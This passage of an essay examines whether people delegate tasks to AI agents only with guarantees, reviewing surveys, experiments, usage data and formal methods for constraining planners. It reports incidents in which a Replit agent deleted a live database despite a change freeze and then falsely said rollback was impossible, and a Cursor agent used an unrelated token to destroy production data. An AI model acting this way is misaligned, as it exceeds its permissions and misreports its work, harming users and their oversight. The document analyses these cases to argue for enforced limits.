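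*Jagged* AI is good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others that look similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents this as an error rate that varies from task to task. A user who knew the error rate for every task would delegate exactly the tasks where it fell below a cut-off. Real users don't know these rates, and the paper assumes that organisations with a lot at stake use a pessimistic estimate that the true rate very probably does not exceed. It justifies this on the grounds that one bad failure can outweigh many small gains, but an average already includes the full harm of such a failure. Using a pessimistic estimate makes more sense for an organisation that could not survive the loss, or that doubts its own estimates.

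Castelfranchi and Falcone go further and suggest that a person may have a threshold of "acceptable damage" and refuse any option that could exceed it, however unlikely the failure and however large the reward. Taken literally, this rule would stop people from flying. It is more reasonable when another option avoids the danger completely, as when someone refuses to let any agent touch the only copy of her files. Even a success rate of 99.999 per cent would not satisfy her, but she could delegate the task after making a backup.

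So people can have good reason to want a firm limit on their losses. The third premise is false if only a proof that the agent will not fail counts as a guarantee, because a check, a backup or a spending limit can be enough. The premise is much closer to the truth if enforced limits and well-supported success rates also count. A backup is still an exception, because it makes a mistake survivable without guaranteeing how the agent will behave.

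### Doctors and pilots

One objection is that people already delegate very important tasks without guarantees. For example, no surgeon can promise that an operation will succeed. O'Neill (2002) notes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people who tell pollsters they do not trust hospital consultants still want operations, and are cross when the hospital delays them.

O'Neill adds that using a service is poor evidence of trust when people have no alternative. The formula gives a similar result. A patient cannot operate on herself, so her w is very low and a surgeon with a modest success rate may be well worth choosing. A modest success rate would not necessarily justify handing an agent a job that she already does well.

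People also have reasons beyond hope to trust professionals. In *Securing Trust Online* (2001), Nissenbaum writes that she trusts an airline pilot mainly because she knows pilots undergo rigorous training, meet strict accreditation requirements, and work within a familiar legal system. The training and accreditation are evidence about how often pilots succeed, and the legal system gives them and their employers reasons to take care. It also helps that the pilot is on the same plane, but that can't be the main reason, since the pilot would not trust her to fly it even though she would be on board too.

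The comparison with doctors and pilots therefore shows that delegating can be rational without a guaranteed outcome, but it also suggests that people want something in place of the guarantee. An agent usually has less to offer. The traveller's booking program, for example, has no licence to lose and will not be stranded with her if it picks the wrong train. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) argue that the people who make, commission and deploy robots must be accountable for them, however autonomous the robots become.

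### Waiting also has a cost

Refusing to delegate without a guarantee can mean giving up a lot of value. If a failure would lose 10,000, an agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has an expected value of 89.9 per task, compared with 60 for doing the work oneself. Someone who does a thousand such tasks by hand while waiting for a proof gives up about 30,000, even after allowing for the one failure she should expect from the agent.

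Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that too little trust causes other problems. People pass over good partners, check so often that they get in the way, and give such detailed instructions that the delegate cannot use its own competence or local knowledge. O'Neill makes a similar complaint about British public services. She says that record-keeping takes up time doctors could spend listening to patients, and that procedures for preparing cases have become so demanding that the police bring fewer criminals to court.

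These are real costs, but the case for going ahead depends heavily on the 99.9 per cent. If the true figure is 99 per cent, delegating those thousand tasks leaves her about 61,000 worse off than doing them herself. Overestimating the figure by less than one percentage point therefore costs her twice as much as waiting would. It would be more sensible to start with tasks where she can undo a failure and move on to the others as evidence builds up, though that would not work for a task that comes up only once.

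### A guarantee covers only what somebody specified

Weld and Etzioni wanted to give the disk-cleaning agent a rule against deleting files that weren't backed up on tape. An agent that followed the rule perfectly could still delete a file whose only backup was on a damaged tape, or one that its owner needed that afternoon. Their method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that its actions have entirely predictable effects. They say they don't yet know how to relax the first two assumptions.

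The value of an incomplete guarantee depends on which failures it prevents. Suppose an agent fails once in a hundred tasks, and each success is worth 100. Half of the failures lose 10,000 and the other half lose 100, so using the agent is worth an average of 99 − 50 − 0.5, or 48.5, per task. A guarantee that prevents the smaller losses raises this only to 49, which is still worse than doing the work by hand. A guarantee that prevents the larger losses raises it to 98.5. A vendor could advertise either guarantee as halving the failure rate, because both prevent the same number of failures.

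This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses guarantees as incomplete, but only if designers can predict which failures will be serious. A partial guarantee may also make people less watchful. Nissenbaum warns that security measures against outsiders can distract people from the threat of insiders until considerable damage is done. She compares this with locking the door against strangers, and cites American homicide figures in which strangers made up only 22 per cent of killers whose relationship to the victim was known.

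### Does a guarantee create trust or make it unnecessary?

Engineers often offer guarantees to make people trust agents, which many philosophers would find odd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone involves accepting that they may let you down, so a person with a guarantee would not need to trust. People can reduce their risk by monitoring and constraining the other party, but past a certain point, the more they do this, the less they trust that party. Nissenbaum likewise calls trust "redundant" where safety is guaranteed, writing that someone in a room with a shackled, violent psychopath may feel safe but does not feel trust.

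Nissenbaum quotes a reply from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who regarded trust as an imperfect substitute for information. On this view, people lose nothing if they can have certainty instead. That seems right for the traveller and her booking agent, because she wants to arrive on time and has no friendship with the software that a guarantee could harm.

Nissenbaum answers that certainty has a drawback, because making an interaction safe usually means restricting it. This applies to agents too, since even an agent that never fails is not worth using if the restrictions on it reduce the value of a success from 100 to below 60. She also cites research in which surveillance weakened people's own motivation to behave well, but this argument applies less well to agents, as there is no obvious reason to expect the same of a booking program.

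Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing trust in the agent from the overall trust a person needs before she will depend on it. Control and guarantees replace trust in the agent but add to overall trust, and can make it sufficient when her trust in the agent alone would not be.

Their other paper expresses the degree of trust as the product of the person's confidence that circumstances will allow success, her confidence in the agent's ability, and her confidence that it will actually do the job. If these are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99, the degree of trust is 0.88. If safer circumstances raise the first value to 0.99, the degree of trust rises to 0.97, although her opinion of the agent has not changed.

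Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish control that prevents mistakes from control that prevents damage after a mistake. In the delegation formula, preventing mistakes raises p and preventing damage lowers L. A spending limit lowers L, so once the traveller has one, she may hand over many more bookings even if her opinion of the agent hasn't improved.

A guarantee does not remove the need for trust altogether. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that control requires trust in the control itself and in whoever operates it, and O'Neill argues that measures to prevent breaches of trust must ultimately rest on trust too. The same issue arises in computer security. In *Cryptography, Trust and Privacy*, Balsa, Nissenbaum and Park examine the common claim that cryptography lets people use online services without having to trust the companies that provide them.

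The value of a control depends on how reliable it is. Suppose that the mechanism limiting a 10,000 loss to 100 fails one time in a hundred when it is needed. A failure by the agent then costs 199 on average, and the success rate the agent needs rises from 80 per cent to about 87. With a card limit, the traveller needs less confidence in her booking agent, but she must trust her bank to decline the payment.

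## What do people in fact hand over to agents, and on what conditions?

Delegating an important task without a guarantee can be rational, but people might still refuse to do it. The claim that they hand over such tasks *only* with a guarantee is a prediction about behaviour, and it is false if many people do so without one. Some researchers have asked people what they would hand over, others have recorded what people do, and the results don't always agree. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers which of their tasks they wanted AI to take over. The ten occupations whose workers wanted this most accounted for only 1.26 per cent of the use of the chatbot Claude.ai. Some of those occupations may be small, but it would be unwise to infer people's behaviour from their stated wishes.

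### What people say they would delegate

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) was an early attempt to find out what correlates with people's willingness to delegate tasks to AI. Lubars and Tan described 100 tasks to American crowdworkers and collected about 1,000 responses, each about one task. Answers ran from 1, doing the task without AI, to 4, leaving it entirely to the AI. The most common answer was 2, in which the person leads and the AI helps, and no task averaged 3.5 or more.

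Lubars and Tan found that people's reported trust in an agent's ability to complete a task reliably was the best predictor of their willingness to delegate it. The correlation was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves, and 0.59 when they imagined giving it to somebody else, such as a doctor. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.) After correcting for the number of tests, the study found no significant correlation between willingness to delegate and the answers to three questions about risk, including how bad a failure would be, or to a question about needing to understand the agent's reasons.

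The result for risk does not fit well with the idea that people become more demanding when more is at stake. The evidence from individual tasks is mixed, and each task received only about five answers. People were more willing to involve AI in planning treatment for flu (2.4) than for cancer (1.6). But they were more willing to hand over scheduling an important business meeting (3.0) than reading their child a bedtime story (1.8). They rated the meeting as riskier, but they wanted to read the story themselves.

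The correlation between trust and delegation is less informative than it looks, because people who expect an agent to do a task well are naturally more willing to let it. Questions about trust and delegation therefore measure nearly the same thing. The correlation also doesn't show where the trust came from, and a guarantee is only one possible source.

In early 2025, Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, who rated 844 of the tasks they did at work. Even though the question told workers to assume that an AI system could do the task completely, the average rating was favourable to automation for only 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Workers were less keen to give up tasks whose loss might threaten their jobs and tasks they enjoyed. A guarantee of good performance would not address their wish to keep doing work they enjoy. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of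 tasks got a favourable rating.

When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28 per cent expressed a fear or another negative feeling. Of that group, 45 per cent, or about one in eight of all the workers asked, doubted the accuracy, capability or reliability of AI. This was the most common worry, well ahead of losing one's job.

On 47.5 per cent of the tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues treat this as a preference for keeping control. But respondents were rating how much collaboration would be needed to do the task effectively, so part of the gap may be because workers had a lower opinion of the technology than the experts did.

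### Nine areas of everyday life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of survey beyond paid work. Between April and July 2026 they questioned 289 American adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one from each area, chosen at random, which gave 2,601 judgements.

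The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Of the answers, 15 per cent were "the entire amount" and 16 per cent were "none". On a scale from 0 to 4, travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. Opinion on personal finance was unusually split, with the third-highest share of people who wanted to hand over everything and the second-highest share who wanted to hand over nothing.

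Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how much each factor mattered with the others held constant. The middle column below gives the change in the 0-to-4 score for each one-point rise in the factor, or for having used AI on the task before. The last column gives odds ratios from a simpler model. For example, each extra point of trust roughly tripled the odds of choosing a higher level of automation.

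| Factor | Change in desired automation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | +0.47 | 3.03 |
| Wanting the AI to take the lead | +0.20 | 1.64 |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.16 | 1.42 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.07 | 1.36 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Concern about privacy | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Trust is again by far the strongest predictor of delegation. A two-point difference in trust is associated with about the same difference in delegation as that between the averages for travel and mental health.

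People who thought a task mattered more for their own long-term well-being, or for people they cared about, did not want significantly less automation. Stakes may still matter, because the main model adjusts for the scenario, which removes differences between tasks such as booking a trip and comforting somebody in distress. The model also holds trust constant, and people may trust an agent less because the task matters more.

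Everyone who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues found a wish for "bounded autonomy" in these answers, where the agent does much of the work and the person stays involved or keeps the final decision. One person wanted an agent to find a suitable appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming".

Of the study's 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 per cent asked the AI for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked it to carry out the task, with 25.6 per cent asking for both. Only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule. The true share who want that right is probably higher, since many people would take it for granted and not write it down.

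### What happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes

In forecasting experiments, many people don't rely on the better forecaster, even though they could earn more money by doing so. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lost confidence in a statistical algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. People who had watched both make forecasts were especially likely to avoid the algorithm, even when it had done better. Researchers now call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

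In the same experiments, most participants who had no information about the algorithm's performance chose to rely on it completely. Evidence of its performance put people off because it showed that the algorithm was imperfect. People also learn from an honest statistical guarantee how often an agent fails, so the guarantee could discourage some who would otherwise have used the agent.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also note that companies selling algorithmic advice, such as the clothing service Stitch Fix, often go to great lengths to present it as human. Other studies find that people are averse to algorithms. Wheeler and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the task, since people rely on algorithms less when they consider a task subjective.

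Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how well 20 school students had done in a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. They could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. A second group could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, a third could replace half of the forecasts, and a fourth could use them however they liked.

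Across the experiments, people chose a forecasting model considerably more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. How much they were allowed to change the forecasts made surprisingly little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts also became more likely to believe the model forecast better than they did.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 per cent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The researchers also showed half of the participants how the model reached its predictions, but this made almost no difference. Of those participants, 63.9 per cent chose the model, compared with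 60.2 per cent of the rest.

The adjustments mostly made the predictions worse. The model's average error was about 80 bicycles, while people who could alter its predictions freely were off by 100. A change of 50 bicycles also offers limited protection against a model whose average error is 80. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, even if it did not make the result much safer, but about half of them accepted the model without any say.

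### Do people keep the riskier actions for themselves?

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could change records. They built a website for managing posts and users, and gave 73 students 16 tasks on it, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Twenty-five students could do each task by hand or ask the agent, a chat assistant, to do it. Another 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The remaining 23 had no assistant.

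People used the assistant as much for deleting as for reading, which is not what we would expect if they saved risky actions for themselves. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for both reading and deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, and these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences between people mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in use. Some people hardly used the assistant even when the researchers had told them to.

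This is weak evidence that people ignore risk. The students were following instructions to delete records in an application built for the experiment, so a mistake would have mattered very little to them. After each successful action, the site also took them to the relevant page, where they could check the result. Counting messages also can't show whether people worded deletion requests more carefully than others.

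Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found a much sharper reaction. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages, on five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

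| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students were more cautious about the email than the assignment, although the researchers had rated the assignment as the higher-stakes task. The difference was large for trust (r = 0.64, where above 0.5 usually counts as large) and larger for wanting the agent to ask first (r = 0.77). A wrong answer about the assignment did no harm until the student acted on it, and the student could check the file first. The email went straight to another person, and nobody could take it back.

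All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the message but still objected, because they might have wanted to change something first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent hadn't acted without their permission. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where the agent surprised eight students by saving a file they hadn't asked for.

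The evidence for regret without error is not quite conclusive. Students rated the email task's success at 3.70 on average, compared with 4.30 or more for every other task, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email also differed from the assignment check in several ways at once. It was irreversible, visible to someone else and socially awkward to get wrong, and a sample of 20 students is too small to establish which of these mattered most.

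### Approving every step, or none

Programmers provide much more evidence about what people do in ordinary work. Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default, so people who wanted it to work without interruption had to change the setting.

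Many people let agents run without approving their actions, and experienced users do so more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. Growing trust may explain the difference, but people who disliked working with the agent may also have given up before their 750th session, and Anthropic points out that it can take people a while to set up the agent the way they want it.

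Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something needs correcting. That is plausible, although people often interrupted for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the agent being slow or stuck.

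Figures from six months later suggest that many people found the approval requests a nuisance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. At some point, 62 per cent of users had switched off the checks or told the agent to stop asking about typed system commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

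Users were much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those the agent proposed. A plan can determine hours of work and is fairly quick to read, whereas permission requests can arrive hundreds of times a day and mostly concern harmless commands. It therefore makes sense to check plans carefully and skip checking many permission requests, though the quality of people's supervision depends on whether they skip the right ones.

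It is hard to tell how much was at stake in these sessions. In Anthropic's separate data on agents that other companies built with its models, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. But some Claude Code users were clearly doing important work. Anthropic reviewed sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and a few per cent of them contained harm that users had not requested and that a model graded as at least as serious as deleting rows from a live company database.

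In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its individual and team plans so that people no longer have to approve an agent's actions one by one. Instead, a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, acknowledges that this check does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The new default will make later usage figures harder to interpret, because people who let the agent work alone may never have changed the setting.

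### Did anyone ask for a guarantee?

No participant in these studies is recorded as asking for proof in advance that an agent would succeed. The closest request came from the OpenClaw students, 13 of whom wanted "better security guarantees", a vague phrase, while 15 wanted a preview before the agent acted. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, 17.2 per cent of the written answers mentioned accuracy, safety or reliability. One person wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had done so.

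However, asking for the right to approve actions can amount to asking for a narrow guarantee. If the email program holds every message until the user presses a button, no message goes out without her consent. That is an enforced limit, like the one on a bank card, even if the students didn't describe it that way. The claim that people want guarantees fits this case quite well, but it fits the programmers badly, since so many of them switched off a similar protection.

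Retained authority has the best experimental support among the conditions that might explain when people delegate, because Bohlen and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants kept it. But those participants were making forecasts, and the result may not apply to agents that take actions. Trust and previous use predict what people say they want to delegate, while individual habit predicts what they do delegate. The evidence that people care about reversibility and ease of checking comes mainly from one small study, which could not separate the two. High stakes alone are a surprisingly poor predictor of delegation, perhaps because few participants in these experiments had much to lose.

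The samples also leave out many of the people who matter most to the claim, such as hospital managers deciding whether an agent may order drugs. Some studies sampled students and paid survey-takers instead. Usage data include only people who chose to use the agent, so they omit anyone who refused for lack of a guarantee. None of the studies randomly assigned people to use the same agent with or without a guarantee on a task where they would lose something if the agent failed. The studies therefore show that people often delegate without a guarantee, but not how many more would delegate with one.

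## Which promises about an agent's behaviour can be enforced or proved?

Between 1994 and 2002, researchers developed three ways to prove that an agent would obey a rule. All three require the agent to follow a plan or policy that a program can inspect. LLM agents seldom follow one, so their users depend mostly on limits imposed from outside the agent.

### Rules that a planner checks before it acts

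Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, programs that take a description of the world, a goal and a list of possible actions, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. They gave the agent rules that let it accept the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking them. This was simpler than scoring every possible state of the world, with low scores for harm, because the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best one.

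They called the stricter kind of rule "dont-disturb". For the agent that has to free disk space, the rule is

dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f still exists as a file).

The letter f stands for any file. In general, a sequence of actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if everything that met condition C at the start still meets it after each action. The agent is responsible only for damage it adds. For example, if a rule protects a user's files from being read by others, and others can already read one of the files, the agent does not have to fix that.

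Dont-disturb rules can never contradict one another, since an agent could obey any set of them by doing nothing. Ordinary rules require certain conditions to be true, and no program can determine for every set of such rules whether they contradict one another.

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each rule. If an effect might break a rule, the planner has four possible responses:

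- It can disavow the problem if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then changes nothing.
- It can confront the problem if the effect happens only under some condition, by planning to make that condition false first.
- It can evade the problem by adding steps that keep the rule satisfied after the action.
- Otherwise it must refuse to use the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

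Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex, a file nobody has backed up. It can't disavow the deletion, because the file exists, and it can't confront it, because deleting a file removes it under all conditions. It can evade the problem by copying the file to tape first, or it can refuse to delete the file and look for something else to delete. If it can free the space only by destroying valuable files, the agent should disobey the order, because dont-disturb rules override direct commands.

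The weaker kind of rule, "restore", lets the agent break a condition temporarily if it restores that condition by the end. The rule ranks below the user's orders, so the agent may leave a file uncompressed if the task requires it. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up. It also checks these new steps, since wiping a kitchen counter may put crumbs on the floor.

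Weld and Etzioni admit that this method does not guarantee tidiness. The planner may choose an action that makes a permanent mess when another would have made none, and it does not go back to try the other action. They could have made it do so, but it might then have had to search every possible plan.

### Rules that no reward can outweigh

Weld and Etzioni assume that each of their planner's actions has a predictable effect. The Electric Elves agents' actions had uncertain effects, since a user might not answer a question. Scerri and colleagues therefore needed rules that would work with the Markov decision process these agents used for planning. In a Markov decision process, each situation is called a state, each score is called a reward, and the resulting plan, which gives an action for every state, is called a policy.

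Users could write four types of rule:

| Type of rule | What the policy must ensure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever entering the state is 0 | The meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action | The probability of ever taking the action in that state is 0 | Acting alone while the user is in her office |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 | Colleagues know whether she is coming |
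| Required action | The probability of eventually reaching the state and taking the action there is 1 | Asking her before the meeting starts |

Value iteration is the usual way to find the best policy. The program gives each state a value based on its immediate reward, then repeatedly updates that value to include the average value of the states the best action could lead to.

Scerri and colleagues replaced this single value with three pieces of information: whether the policy could break a prohibition from that state, which requirements it is certain to meet, and its expected reward. The program compares actions by these criteria in that order. An action with an expected reward of 1 and no chance of breaking a prohibition therefore ranks above one with an expected reward of 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of breaking one.

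Prohibitions can also rule out earlier actions that the user never forbade. Suppose a user forbids meetings at noon and forbids the agent to start an 11:45 meeting without her. If the agent can only start the meeting without her or postpone it by 15 minutes, it has no permitted action at 11:45. The algorithm then treats 11:45 as forbidden too, so the agent can't postpone an 11:30 meeting by 15 minutes.

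Scerri and colleagues proved that an agent following the resulting policy has zero probability of breaking a prohibition if and only if the algorithm marks its starting state as safe. The proof sorts states by how many steps they are from a possible violation. The algorithm first marks states that break a rule immediately as unsafe, then states that could lead to one of those in a single step, and so on. Because the number of states is finite, the algorithm eventually finds every state from which the policy could lead to a violation.

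The paper only sketches the matching proof for requirements. The algorithm treats some loops more strictly than the definition suggests. If an agent could go round a loop for any number of steps before it meets a requirement, the algorithm counts this as a failure, even if the agent is certain to leave the loop eventually.

The proof for prohibitions depends only on which probabilities are zero, not on their exact values or on the rewards. If the designers think a user replies within five minutes 60 per cent of the time and the true figure is 6 per cent, the agent may choose badly but still won't break a prohibition. If they leave a possible outcome out of the model, the proof no longer guarantees that the agent will obey the prohibitions.

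Designers can't solve this by giving every conceivable outcome a tiny probability, because every state could then lead to a violation. When every option carries some risk of breaking a prohibition, the algorithm treats a one-in-a-million chance the same as a certainty, and chooses between the options by requirements and then reward. It can at least warn the user beforehand that it can't obey all the rules.

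### Checking again after the agent learns

An agent that learns may change a plan that somebody has already verified. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) studied agents whose plans are finite-state automata. These are diagrams of states connected by arrows, and a condition on each arrow specifies which actions cause the move.

A model checker is a program that searches every state such a plan can reach. It either confirms that a rule always holds or gives an example of the plan breaking it. Gordon mentions a case in which a model checker found an error in a system for making buildings more resistant to earthquakes. The error would have made the vibrations worse.

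In Gordon's main example, one rover collects samples on another planet and passes them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander must eventually receive something. The model checker confirmed that the combined plan obeys both rules, which most readers could not tell by looking, even though each machine's plan has only two or three states.

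If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander may need to change its plan quickly, and a full check could take too long. Gordon worked out which kinds of change are safe to make without a new check.

| Change to a verified plan | Rules such as "never do X" | Rules such as "after X, eventually do Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an arrow or narrow its condition | Still hold | Still hold |
| Move a condition to another existing arrow from the same state, or stay in that state instead of leaving | Still hold | Need a new check |
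| Add an arrow or widen its condition | Need a new check | Need a new check |
| Move a condition to a new arrow leading to a different state | Need a new check | Need a new check |

A plan obeys a rule if every sequence of actions it allows obeys the rule. Removing an arrow from the plan can't add any sequences, so the plan still obeys the rule. The lander can therefore stop using its broken transmitter without a new check. Letting the agent stay in the same state doesn't make any new action possible, so the "never" rules still hold. But the agent may then stay there forever, which would break rules that require it to do something.

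For other changes, Gordon saved time by checking only the parts of the plan that the change could affect. In tests, one of these methods was up to half a billion times faster than a standard check. The paper does not explain how an agent should repair a plan that fails.

The changes to an agent's plan that preserve every rule are those that remove options. A plan with no options left would obey all the rules, so the agent also has to make sure its plan can still do something useful. An agent that learns to do something new usually has to be checked against the rules again.

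Gordon points out that designers could instead block a forbidden action when the agent tries it. Nobody would then know whether the plan was any good without that action, a drawback that designers of LLM agents mostly have to accept.

### Instructions and outside limits

An LLM agent has no short list of states and actions for a model checker to search. The LLM computes each action from a huge number of learned values and a text that includes the user's instructions, the agent's previous steps and whatever it has just read.

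A rule in the prompt, such as "never delete anything without asking", may make unapproved deletions much less likely, but the prompt has no mechanism for checking the agent's chosen action against the rule and blocking violations. In this respect, the rule is like a large penalty in a Markov decision process, which other considerations can still outweigh.

Limits set outside the model can restrict what an agent does however the model responds to its instructions, as long as they work and the agent can't get round them. Permissions determine what the agent's passwords and access tokens allow it to do, isolation keeps its work in a separate copy of the system, and a spending cap limits how much it can spend. Backups only help people to recover after something has gone wrong.

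Researchers recommended rules of this kind for human-agent teams long before LLM agents existed. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues looked to animals and human societies for ways to keep order among agents. They draw on the idea that much of human culture, including customs and rules, exists to control people's behaviour. They also describe how animals, like drivers using turn signals, show what they are about to do, giving others time to help or get out of the way.

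Some protections fall between an instruction and a fixed limit. A program separate from the agent now checks each of Claude Code's actions, but it has to classify which actions are dangerous and can make mistakes. A fixed limit, such as a token without permission to delete anything, does not depend on that classification.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze on changes was in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

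The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns to an earlier version, could not restore the data. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder described the incident in a post two days later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match.

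The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups in the same volume. Crane could at first restore only a three-month-old copy. The next day people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

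The hosting company, Railway, later recovered all the data, according to its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The AI Incident Database also records that Railway helped to recover data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This list, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it only after he asked. One of the quoted rules prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent had deleted a storage volume, which is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly apply. Better wording might have helped, but Crane concludes more broadly that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

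| Protection | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Present, but did not prevent the deletion | Present, but did not prevent the deletion |
| Separation of test work from live data | Not automatic, and Replit introduced it afterwards | A test environment existed, but the agent could read a token that worked on live data |
| Delay before a deletion takes effect | Not reported | 48 hours on Railway's website, but none for commands sent directly by software |
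| Recoverable copy | Available, and Lemkin used it | Stored at another site, and Railway recovered the data |

Separating the databases would probably have prevented the Replit deletion, because an agent working on the test database would have had no access to the live one. In the PocketOS case, Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not, and that his company had created the one involved only to manage web domains. Abdelwahab says customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process made it easy to create one with access to the whole account.

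A token restricted to the test environment would have protected the live data. But this kind of restriction doesn't limit what a token can do within its environment. Judging by Abdelwahab's description, a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

The 48-hour delay would have been the most dependable protection, because it would have worked whichever token the agent found. It gives people notice before the action takes effect, much like the signals that Feltovich and colleagues describe. Railway has since extended it to commands sent by software, and now also delays the deletion of backups.

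The stored copies prevented a permanent loss in both cases, but neither owner knew at first that he could get everything back. Lemkin had believed the agent, and Crane was still waiting for an answer from Railway after more than 30 hours. A backup the owner doesn't know about can limit the loss, but it doesn't prevent disruption while the data is missing, and it can't help the owner decide whether to delegate.

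Both accounts of the PocketOS deletion come from parties with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway had customers to reassure. But they agree about the token, the command and the lack of any delay. Such accidents have continued since. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Proofs about the code that agents write

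While companies were adding these limits, AI systems were becoming much better at proving software correct. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account from the software-verification company Galois, found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a person to act as its project manager.

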